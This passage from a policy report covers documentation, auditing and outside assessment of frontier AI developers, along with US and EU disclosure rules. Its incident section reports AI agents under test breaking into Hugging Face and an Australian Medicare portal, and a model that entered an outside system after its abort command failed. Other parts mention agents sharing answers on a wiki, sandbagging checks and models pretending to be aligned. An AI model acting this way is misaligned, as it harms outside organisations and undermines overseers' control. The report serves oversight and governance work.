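| Meeting | Members received the papers on 2 June and met on 12 June. |
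| Objection | Head of the challenge function: nobody has tested the filter and the monitoring together. If everyone who beats the filter also beats the monitoring, the risk is 1 in 25,000. |
| Answer | Responsible executive: the two safeguards look for different signals, so this is unlikely. Joint test due by 15 July. The board committee upheld the decision on 20 June. |
| Approval ends | If the joint test fails, the model gets a new tool, or someone publishes a way around the filter; otherwise on 20 December. |

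A year later, an outsider with access to this record and the log can redo the arithmetic (200 × 0.01 × 0.001 × 0.0005). They can see that the trial with novices used an older build, and ask whether anyone repeated it. They can also see that the company went ahead although its own reviewer thought the risk might be four times the limit, and they may well conclude that the release should have waited for the joint test. They could not have done any of this if the minutes had said only "the committee discussed the safeguards and approved the release".

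The secretary shouldn't belong to the product team. Any correction should be dated and leave the original text in place. Some executives will worry that a detailed record could be used against them in court, and may speak less freely. A standard can reduce this problem by requiring a record of the reasons and the formal objections but not a transcript of the discussion.

### Publication and filing duties in California, New York and the EU

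Under SB 53, every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified model. According to the text that AGORA reproduces, the report must include basic facts, such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must add summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps it took under its framework. A system card that contains all this counts as the report.

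New York's law has the same rules on transparency reports, so one document can serve both states. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* covers the remaining differences. Signatories of the EU Code write a much longer Model Report.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public document at release | Transparency report | Transparency report | Summary of the Model Report, if needed to assess or reduce systemic risk |
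| Document for the regulator at release | None | None | Full Model Report |
| Framework | Yearly review; publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days | Same as California | Publish a summary and its updates, if needed to assess or reduce systemic risk |
| Regular filings | Summary of risk assessments for internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Same, but the state office must agree to any other schedule | Updated Model Report at least every six months for the most capable models, with some exceptions |
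| How long to keep records | Five years for the full text of redacted documents | Same as California | At least ten years after market release for the main technical documents |

The Model Report is due by the time the model goes on the EU market. The AI Office can allow up to 15 more business days if the company immediately sends an interim report with its reasons for proceeding and the Office thinks the company is acting in good faith. Each update to the report needs a version number, a date and an explanation of what changed.

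The EU's regulator therefore gets far more detail than either American state does, while the EU public may get only a summary. The American reports are public but can lack detail. An analysis for the California Assembly called SB 53 a "very light-touch approach". A common standard should require developers to give the regulator a full report, as the EU does, and to publish a document at every release, as the states do.

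Both state laws have a gap for internal deployment. They treat a model as deployed only once a third party can use it, so a company can use a model internally for a year without publishing a transparency report. The regulator gets a confidential summary of any risk assessment, and California lets the company change to another "reasonable" schedule for these summaries just by giving written notice. New York requires agreement to the new schedule, which is better because a company could otherwise time its filings to fall after its launches. A public risk report that covers unreleased models would fill most of the gap.

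The 30-day rule on framework changes has a similar weakness. A company could apparently loosen a safeguard, release a model under the looser rule and explain the change four weeks later. DLA Piper (2025) points out that SB 53 doesn't define the "material modification" that triggers the duty, so the company is also the first to judge whether a change counts. A standard should require companies to publish each change before it takes effect, with the old and new wording side by side. It could exempt urgent changes that tighten the rules.

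New York also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement and renew it at least every two years. According to the New York State Senate text, the statement names the company's main owners and three contacts, and a company that fails to file can be penalized $1,000 a day. More importantly, the state office can add reporting and publication duties by regulation, including a duty to send it the framework. ARI proposes that a federal regulator publish every developer's framework in one public catalogue. If the catalogue kept old versions, the public could see when a company changed a promise.

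*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report on implementing SB 53, also uses "trust but verify" to describe the law's approach. The government checks the evidence that companies disclose and learns enough from it to write better rules later. According to the report, one of the choices California still has to make is how detailed frameworks should be.

In a critique of OpenAI's proposals for governing frontier AI, the Institute for Security and Technology argues that comparable transparency reports depend on methods that don't exist yet. That is a good reason not to rank companies by their test scores. But a standard can already require each company to state which version of a model it tested, how many attempts the model had and which criterion the company applied.

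### What a company may withhold

California and New York let a company decide for itself what to redact from its published documents to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the kind of redaction and the reason, but only as far as secrecy allows. In the EU, the public summary may leave out commercially sensitive information and anything that would weaken the safeguards if published. The AI Office still gets the full report, except where national security law requires redactions.

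Companies are often right to withhold details for public safety. A system card that described exactly where a model helps most with making a pathogen would help attackers. Trade secrecy is easier to abuse as a reason to withhold information. A description of a training method could help a rival, but the result of a safety test seldom would. A standard could list facts that a company may never withhold from the public, such as whether a released model has crossed a capability threshold and whether an outside evaluator objected to the release.

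The security team should propose redactions and the challenge function should approve them. Marketing staff should have no say in what is redacted. The regulator, which has the full text, should be able to order publication.

A black bar at least shows the reader that something is missing. A summary can omit a whole test without leaving any sign, and summaries are what the state laws require. Two rules would help:

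- **Fixed headings.** The company must fill in every heading or mark it "withheld", with the reason.
- **Numbered tests.** The system card lists the number and subject of every relevant entry in the evaluation log. If the list has 40 tests and the card discusses 31, the reader knows to ask about the other nine.

Sometimes the subject of a test is secret, for example when a government ran it with classified material. The card can then give only the number, and an outside evaluator who has seen the full version can say whether the missing material would change the conclusion.

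### Late, missing and unclear documents

Ziosi and colleagues describe the use of model cards and system cards as uneven. Two cases from spring 2025 show how the label a developer gives a model can delay or remove the duty to publish a card. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to users in March, calling the release experimental, and published the model card about three weeks later. In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, on the grounds that it wasn't a frontier model.

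SB 53 now weakens the first argument, because its duty depends on whether third parties can use the model. But it exempts access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model, and a company might try to claim that exemption for a preview. An "experimental" product that anyone can use is a reason for suspicion, and so is a system card dated after the release.

A card can also be published on time but describe tests of something other than the released model. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic looked for sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) in 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts from its tests of dangerous capabilities. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Opus 4.6* that the transcripts came from a mixture that included two partly trained versions as well as the final one. Testing early versions can reveal problems sooner, but a clean result from this mixture is weaker evidence about the final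 model than a clean result from 1,000 of that model's own transcripts. The warning signs are missing version numbers and results that combine several versions.

Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was right to release the model, but he also found that it had stated some conclusions without giving reasons. For example, the model scored lower than its predecessor on parts of a test of whether it could carry out a harmful side task unnoticed. Anthropic was confident that the lower score was real but, according to Mowshowitz, didn't explain why it was confident.

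The most serious dispute so far concerns OpenAI's compliance with SB 53. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused the company of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) describes a broader accusation that the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, made in September. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May, sets out risk tiers from one to three and covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra didn't mention the tiers.

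OpenAI replied that it was confident in its compliance. The three cards used its older *Preparedness Framework*, which the company called the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. OpenAI said the newer document explains how its practices fit particular legal requirements. But the Midas Project points out that the older framework has no assessment for loss of control.

OpenAI's defence has some support in its framework, which requires tiers for estimating risks only "where appropriate and practicable". The framework also defines no tiers for manipulation, where it describes OpenAI's approach as exploratory, so nobody could have checked a tier for that risk. Loss of control is harder for the company to explain, because the framework states that OpenAI reviews the tiers for each category when it decides whether to accept the remaining risk. If OpenAI did this for Astra, SB 53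 seems to require a summary of the result, and if it didn't, it seems to have departed from its own framework. Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2025) shows that omitting a required summary or departing from the framework can bring a penalty, though only a court could decide whether OpenAI broke the law.

Readers can check any company the same way, by searching its system card for the categories and levels in its framework. If they don't appear, the company has reached its conclusion without showing the criteria it promised to use. A standard could prevent this by requiring each company to use a single framework, or to provide a table showing how the levels in one framework correspond to those in the other.

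### The cost in staff time

Safety staff are scarce, and paperwork takes biosecurity specialists away from testing models. OpenAI published three major system cards between June and September 2026, and a company that releases models that often could keep its best testers writing for much of the year. Both states prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. Cautious lawyers may still make every sentence vaguer, and specialists would then be spending their time on documents of little use to readers.

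This objection is right about paperwork that is duplicated or kept only for show, but it is much weaker against the evaluation log and the decision record. Testers can't repeat their own test if they don't write down the version and settings, and a committee that can't state its reasons in two pages probably hasn't thought its decision through. Software can record most of the log automatically.

The existing texts also let companies reuse their work. The EU Code lets a signatory refer to reports it has already given the AI Office, or cover several closely linked models in one report. It lets smaller companies give less detail. Professional writers can turn the records into a system card, if the testers check the result. States could save companies more time by accepting the same documents in the same format.

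The remaining burden will sometimes delay a release, which is acceptable for a model that could contribute to a catastrophe. A small update that doesn't need a full review should need only a line in the register of changes. Once a year, the company should ask who used each document and for what decision, and propose dropping those nobody used.

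## Internal audit and outside assessment

Good records are of little use if only the people who made the decisions read them. A standard must therefore require assessors who took no part in those decisions, whether they work for the company, an outside organisation or the state. It must also specify which question the assessors are answering, because readers can easily mistake a good result on one question for a good result on another.

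### Three questions for an assessor

Suppose a company requires its challenge function to see test results two weeks before a release. An assessor could ask three things about this requirement.

1. **Does the procedure exist?** The assessor reads the rule and checks that someone with the authority to do so approved it. This might take an afternoon.
2. **Does the company follow it?** The assessor compares release dates with the dates on which reviewers got the results, and asks the reviewers whether the dates are right.
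3. **Is it good enough?** The assessor asks whether two weeks is long enough to find a flaw in a difficult biology test. This takes someone who knows how such tests go wrong, and a view on how much risk the public should bear.

A compliance assessment checks whether a developer follows its own framework, and an adequacy assessment checks whether that framework is good enough. A company whose staff follow a weak framework will pass a compliance assessment but fail an adequacy assessment.

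ARI would eventually let accredited private firms assess compliance, but would never let them judge adequacy. It argues that compliance is a technical finding against a fixed, published text, while a judgement of adequacy affects public policy and helps determine what the next version of the standards requires. A private firm with the final word on adequacy would in effect decide how much danger the public must accept.

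This is persuasive for binding decisions. The main difficulty is that governments may lack the experts. ARI accepts that developers have the deepest technical expertise, but expects lack of time to limit government examiners sooner than lack of competence. That seems optimistic, since governments have to recruit from the same small pool of specialists as the companies. ARI proposes special hiring and pay powers, like those of the US national laboratories.

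Private assessors can still publish non-binding opinions on adequacy. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR considered weak evidence because of its sample size, its question framing and the known difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such surveys. METR's opinion gave readers of the report a good reason for caution.

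Assessors need to test models as well as inspect the company. ARI points out that a test can show that a model crossed a threshold while the company did nothing, and an inspection can show that the company never ran the test.

### What a sample proves

Auditors can rarely check every decision, so they usually judge compliance from a sample. Suppose an auditor picks 40 decisions at random from 5,000 and finds that all 40 followed the procedure. If the company had broken the procedure in 7.2% of all decisions, the chance of drawing 40 good ones would be 0.928^40, or about 5%. The auditor can therefore be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 7.2%, or roughly 360 of the 5,000 decisions.

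If the sample contains no failures, the limit is roughly three divided by the sample size. Lowering it to 5% takes 59 decisions without a failure, and lowering it to 1% takes 299. If one of the original 40 decisions had broken the procedure, the limit would rise to about 11%.

These figures apply only if the auditor draws the sample from a complete list. If the company picks the 40 files, the auditor learns almost nothing about the rest. Even a random sample can miss the decisions that matter most. If a company made 12 major releases and 1,000 small updates in a year, a random sample of 40 would contain no major release about 61% of the time. A standard should require auditors to check every major release and sample only the small updates.

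A sample of a given size is more informative when it comes from a smaller set. If the company made only 60 decisions and a random 40 of them all followed the procedure, the auditor could be 95% confident that at most two of the 60 broke it. But no sample of this kind, however large, can show whether the procedure is adequate.

### How internal audit would work

Gomez and colleagues describe how a frontier developer could build an internal audit function, the third of the three lines. A Chief Audit Executive proposes a plan, usually for the next 12 months, and the board approves it. The plan starts from the company's most serious risks rather than covering each department in turn. The EU Code requires signatories to assign responsibility for this kind of assurance, but lets them choose who does the work.

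The paper divides the scope into three levels. The frequencies in the table adapt its suggestions.

| Level | What auditors check | How fast findings go out of date | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether tests reflect real behaviour; whether filters hold up under attack | Fast, because attackers find new methods | Two to four times a year for the highest risks |
| System | Access to model weights, logging, monitoring, incident response | More slowly | Yearly, with continuous automated checks |
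| Governance | Who decides, whether warnings reach the board, whether releases had the required approval | Slowest | Yearly |

Model audits give the most direct evidence about dangerous abilities, but they need scarce specialists and can delay releases. They also don't show whether a thief could steal the weights. Governance audits are the cheapest, since auditors mostly read documents and interview people, but their results can be falsely reassuring. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit-reporting company Equifax had risk registers and incident-response policies, but it had failed to patch known vulnerabilities, which attackers used.

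A developer eventually needs its models, systems and governance assessed. Systems and governance are the better place to start, because outside evaluators already test models. Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone was checking company-wide governance or compliance with safety frameworks at the end of 2025.

The company can staff internal audit with its own employees, hire a firm to do all the work, or combine a permanent head of audit with outside specialists. Its own auditors know the business and can see secret material without it leaving the company. But outsiders may feel that the company is checking its own work, and an auditor recruited from the safety team could end up auditing controls they helped design. A hired firm can start quickly and brings tested methods, but it has to learn how the company works in practice and may also be trying to sell it consulting services.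 The British bank Monzo began with a hired firm in 2018, then used a mix of hired and in-house auditors, and had moved most of the work in-house by 2024.

The paper favours the mixture, which seems right for a frontier developer. The permanent head can restrict the most sensitive files to a few people while specialists work on the rest. However, the specialists must see real evidence. When METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk in 2025, it worked mainly from the company's answers to a detailed list of assumptions and did not inspect most of the underlying material. A board shouldn't treat such a review as equivalent to an inspection.

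Internal audit can't replace the challenge function because it is too slow to stop a bad release. Yearly audits are normal for high-risk areas in other industries, but the paper cites an estimate that a major frontier model comes out about every 110 days, so a company could release three between audits. Quarterly audits are rare even in dangerous industries, because each one lasts weeks and takes up the time of the people being audited. Even a rapid review after an incident takes six to eight weeks. Automated checks can run continuously, but someone then has to audit the checking software.

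Auditors need interviews, incident records and system logs to find out what a company does, because policies and organisation charts show only what it intends. In the case of Boeing's 737 MAX, written procedures existed, but only audits of actual practice revealed that staff systematically failed to follow them. The company can protect the most dangerous material, such as model weights, by using a secure room, short supervised sessions or limits on how much an auditor can view. If it still refuses access, the auditors should state that they can give only limited assurance and explain what they couldn't check.

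Gomez and colleagues reason from banking and other established industries and did not test any of these options at an AI company. They leave open which staffing arrangement is best. Under any design, internal auditors report to the board, and the public may never learn what they found.

### METR at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic is the closest outside assessment so far. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. METR cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices, but it can require redactions in narrow categories.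 METR can publicly dispute those redactions without revealing the redacted content.

METR is the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic has two lower tiers:

- Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report on these terms.
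- Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can dispute.

Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) lists four conditions that Anthropic thinks an evaluator of frontier models must meet: expertise, financial and operational independence, sufficient access, and freedom to publish without prior restrictions. Expertise includes the ability to notice when a test has failed, for example because the model was only pretending to be aligned. These are good conditions, but SecureBio's current terms don't meet the last one. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review.

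Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. But those examiners work for the state and the bank can't send them away, while METR is there because Anthropic invited it. The team may also be too small. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects the team to spend most of its capacity keeping up with internal documents and to leave some things unreviewed. Krell and the other commentators in that article work for security companies, which would gain from a larger market for the audits, testing or related products they sell. He is still right that six people are too few, which is a reason to publish what the team did not examine.

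In a separate project, METR assessed how fast Anthropic's models are improving. The assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October and was published on 5 November. It drew on staff interviews and internal data about training, computing power and unreleased models. In informal polls, employees had estimated that the newest model let them work up to 12 times faster. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because staff had put little effort into them and because faster individuals don't make the whole company faster by the same amount.

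METR also compared Anthropic's public August risk report with a private version and other internal data. It found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. This is the best example so far of what deep access can add, because nobody could have established the understatement from the public text alone. But readers had only the understated version for more than two months before the correction came.

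### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September 2026 that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". The company announced its first agreements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each of the four assessors has a separate task.

| Assessor | Task at OpenAI | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or controls, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI approves which staff they can speak to freely |
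| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) | One training run; the parties haven't settled the scope of a second assessment, on monitoring |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training, to find and correct faults | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

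Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) divides its questions about subversion into four parts: whether training rewards it, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens during internal use, and whether it would show up in a model's reasoning. Transluce's staff will examine how well OpenAI's tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task as intended), according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. A flaw in those tests would weaken every safety case that relies on them.

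But this is well short of employee-like access. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved approaches Apollo, Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

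In many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the assessor's team, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI. A company may need to run security checks on visitors, but it shouldn't be able to reject someone for having criticised it. A standard could let the company object only on listed security grounds and have a third party decide whether each objection is valid.

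A more important gap is that none of the four assessments is mainly meant to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers that check an evaluator's primary function. The four projects examine models, training and tests, so they could support an assessment of adequacy, but mostly not one of compliance. Transluce's follow-up, planned for early 2027, would come closer to checking compliance because it would include information on how test results affect release decisions.

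The White House Accord requires its signatories to hire outside auditors by 31 December. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that the programme's assessments support its commitments under the accord. They may, but the accord calls for an outside assessment of the company's internal controls, which would also require someone to check who approved what.

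Time also limits outside assessments. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face's systems in July, two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated at OpenAI for six days in total. They had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. According to Mother Jones, one of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that these agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Assessors will probably depend on AI more as the amount of evidence grows, so a standard should require them to report how much of it a person read.

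### Redaction, attestation and delay

Companies have several ways to control what an assessor publishes, even without a veto.

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the November assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. Zvi notes that the redactions included the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR reported seeing no significant bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, though it was not confident about this. Readers can't check the reasoning, and METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

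Anthropic's Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In the statement that ETV Bharat carried, he argued that explaining exactly what drives the acceleration would be commercially sensitive and would give others "a roadmap" for going faster. The second reason is serious, because publishing the details could increase the risk METR was investigating. But it is a reason to withhold the evidence only from the public and competitors, and a regulator or second assessor could still check the full version.

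McCandlish described the November assessment as separate from the work of the embedded evaluators, whose October terms allow only narrow redactions. The assessment's heavy redactions therefore don't show that those terms have failed. The embedded evaluators' first report will be a better test of the terms.

**Attestation.** Apollo can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects the company from rumours, since an employee may misremember or know only part of the story. But it also lets a company keep an accurate account out of a report by declining to confirm it. Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions. A standard should preserve this right and also let the assessor send the unconfirmed account to the regulator.

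Three safety researchers recently dismissed by OpenAI argued that the whole arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide things. They have a dispute with OpenAI, but they also worked closely on the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI's stated reason for dismissing them was that they had shared information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration, so their former colleagues may now be nervous about speaking even to approved assessors.

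In September, OpenAI published seven principles for assessors, including one that allows time to fix findings before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). This delay is sensible for a security flaw, because early publication would help attackers. It makes much less sense when an executive has skipped a required review, because the company can't undo that by delaying publication. A standard could allow up to, say, 45 days for exploitable flaws and five working days for everything else, which is enough to correct factual errors. The regulator should get every finding immediately.

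METR's earlier arrangements required it to submit certain evaluation reports to companies for approval. The agreements behind its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* gave it a stronger right to publish, since the participating companies could not block the joint report. METR acknowledged, however, that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability.

### Who pays, who chooses and who licenses

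METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, but it relies on companies for the access and free model use its research needs. This gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. So far METR seems to have resisted this pressure. It criticised Anthropic's February report in May, got employee-like access in October, and criticised the August report in November. A standard shouldn't assume that every assessor will be as willing to criticise the companies it relies on.

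Other assessors have more obvious commercial interests. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. Apollo offers a monitoring product, Watcher. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's project looks much like contract work. None of this shows that their findings will be wrong, but each assessor should disclose what else it sells to AI companies, and a firm shouldn't assess controls it designed or software it supplied.

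ARI proposes several safeguards for a future market in private verification:

- Developers pay into a fund that the regulator runs, and the fund pays the assessors.
- No assessor may earn more than a set share of its revenue from one developer.
- Assessors rotate periodically, and rules limit moves between jobs at assessors and at the developers they examine.
- The government accredits assessors separately for each area of risk and inspects their work.

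The fund is useful but isn't enough by itself, because if the developer still chooses the assessor, an assessor who wants to be chosen again has the same reason to be lenient, whoever pays. ARI's proposal would partly solve this by having two examiners for each area of risk. The government would do all the examinations at first, then share the work with an accredited private assessor chosen by the developer. In the last phase, the developer would choose one private assessor and the government would assign another, and the government would still do a share of the examinations itself. A marked difference between two assessments would prompt a review.

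If a regulator assigns the assessor, it may pick someone who doesn't understand the company's systems, and the developer has to give a stranger access to its secrets. There are also so few qualified teams that excluding those with conflicts of interest may leave nobody to assign. Until there are more, a reasonable compromise is for the regulator to approve a list of assessors, the developer to rank them, and the regulator to choose.

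At present, almost anyone can call themselves an AI auditor without a licence, and two California bills from 2025 proposed different remedies. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency before certain audits and would give people a way to report misconduct. This would make auditors easier to trace, but enrolment wouldn't show that they are competent. Early versions of SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI developers, giving certified developers a defence against some civil claims for harm.

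That reward would encourage companies to join a voluntary scheme, but it would also make a lenient certifier very valuable to a company that expected to be sued. ARI argues, by contrast, that passing an examination should never give a developer immunity or even a presumption in its favour. It would give private assessors some protection from liability while the government examines the same area, and reduce that protection once others rely mainly on the assessors' work. For severe risks ARI's position is better, since neither the developer nor the assessor should gain from an examination that misses something.

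### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

Certification is the most familiar form of outside assessment. ISO writes standards but doesn't issue certificates. A company hires a certification body, which first reviews its documents and then visits to see whether staff follow them. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a lighter check at least once a year. A national accreditation body can check the certification body, and ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for certification bodies that assess AI management systems.

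Certification has a more developed licensing system than any other assessment of frontier developers, but the company still chooses and pays the certifier. The certificate also mostly shows that the required processes exist and are followed, because the standard lets the company set its own risk criteria.

A regulator could still use a certificate to save work. If a certifier has recently checked training records, document control and internal audits for the team that builds frontier models, a frontier assessor can rely on much of that work and spend the time saved on capability tests, safeguards and release decisions. The assessor should recheck a few of the certifier's findings.

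## Incidents, corrective action and revision

An assessor's finding makes nobody safer until the company fixes the fault, and some faults come to light only after a model has done something it shouldn't. A standard should set out in advance what the company does then:

1. **Detect.** Staff or monitoring software notice that something is wrong.
2. **Contain.** The employee on duty stops the activity and saves the records.
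3. **Notify.** The company tells the people affected and the regulator.
4. **Investigate.** It works out what happened, how far it spread and why.
5. **Correct.** It removes the cause.
6. **Check the correction.** Someone who didn't design the fix tries to make it fail.
7. **Change the standard.** If everyone followed the rules and the event still happened, the rules need to change.

The steps overlap in practice. The company has to give notice before the investigation is finished, and the investigators may find something that requires the company to return to containment.

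### Incidents, near misses and nonconformities

An incident is an event in which a model, or a failure of its safeguards, causes harm or gives someone or something access it should not have. A near miss is an event that could easily have become an incident but didn't because of luck or a late safeguard. A nonconformity is a failure to follow a rule, whether or not it has consequences.

Suppose a company's procedure requires it to test models' hacking skills in a sealed environment. A technician leaves an internet connection open, which is a nonconformity. A model finds the connection and reads a public web page, which is a near miss. The next model tested uses the connection to break into another company's systems, which is an incident. A company that records only incidents will not learn about the open connection until after the break-in.

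Severe incidents are also too rare to learn much from, while the other two kinds are common. They may be too common to investigate individually, since Anthropic's systems alone flag about 100,000 transcripts a week. A standard should therefore require the company to log all three, investigate the serious ones and send the regulator a quarterly summary of the rest. The regulator shouldn't treat a high count as a bad sign, because a company that looks harder will find more incidents.

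Some events don't fit the usual incident categories. In September 2026 outside researchers found about 18,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a little-known German wiki, which the agents had turned into a message board for sharing answers. According to Muncaster (2026), in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*, OpenAI said that AI developers "do not yet have a clear standard for how to report misalignment". OpenAI promised a framework within weeks. A common standard could count any unauthorised contact between a model and an outside system as at least a near miss.

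### The agent incidents of 2026

In several cases in 2026, AI agents under test reached external systems that nobody had authorised them to enter. The table shows how long each step took in the best-documented cases.

| Case | Outside access | Developer found it | Developer told those affected | Public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19–20 July | 20 July | 16 July from Hugging Face; 21 July from OpenAI |
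| Anthropic, first three cases | April onwards | 24 July | 27 July, though it had not reached one organisation by 30 July | 30 July |
| Anthropic, fourth case | January | August | By 9 September | 9 September |
| OpenAI and an Australian health site | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | Later in the year, from the prime minister |

Meta has also disclosed a case in which a model reached beyond its test environment, as Infosecurity Magazine noted.

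OpenAI had several warnings before its agents reached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives the dates. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. The staff on call linked it to a test of hacking skills but advised that the test didn't have to stop. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal system. The responders took the system offline and made repairs, and the tests resumed on 7 July. By 8 July, agents were on the internet again.

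Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company had already reported it to law enforcement but didn't know whose agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer worried about its own data. The two companies connected their investigations only on 20 July.

OpenAI notified Hugging Face quickly once it understood what had happened, but it took far too long to reach that understanding. The leaders responsible for incident response had not grasped what the early signs meant, and OpenAI accepts that some of those signs could have triggered an earlier response. The delay was partly due to gaps in monitoring. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) cites an employee who said that OpenAI carefully monitored agents on its internal coding platform but did not by default monitor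 models under evaluation.

Anthropic found its first three cases, all break-ins, because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic began the search on 23 July and stopped all its cyber tests the same day. The two affected organisations it had reached by 30 July had noticed nothing. How these cases were found is a strong argument for sharing incident reports between developers.

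In the Australian case, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the timeline from documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, but waited another 29 days to report it, in an email to a mailbox for tip-offs from the public. Staff at the agency first saw the email almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived.

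The damage was small. The agent saw aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. But the same delays, some of which the government caused, would have applied to a serious breach.

### Containment and the rehearsed shutdown

A company that has never practised shutting down a model doesn't know whether it can. OpenAI began stopping the test runs about five and a half hours after the alert of 19 July. By 23 July staff had reported that all work with the main model's family was shut down, but on 29 July the company found and stopped another version, which was little used. Finding every copy had taken ten days, even though the emergency had the whole company's attention.

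In Anthropic's fourth case, the model accidentally made its task impossible and tried to abort it, but the command failed because of a fault in the test software. The model tried to abort seven more times, then looked for other routes and got into an outside system. The session ended only when the model had used up its computing allowance. Testing the abort command beforehand would probably have revealed the fault.

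A standard should require a shutdown drill at least twice a year and after any major change to the company's systems. A useful drill has these parts:

- It starts without warning, outside office hours, with the usual decision-maker unavailable.
- Staff list every place the model runs, including test environments, internal tools, cloud partners and saved versions.
- They shut down a real service of low importance and time how long it takes from the order to the last copy stopping.
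- A separate team confirms from network records that nothing is still running.
- Staff preserve the logs and a secured copy of the model, which investigators will need.
- The company names who may restart the model and what evidence that person must see first.

A sudden stop can also hurt people, for example if a hospital relies on the model. The company should therefore practise smaller steps too, such as removing the model's internet access or limiting its use.

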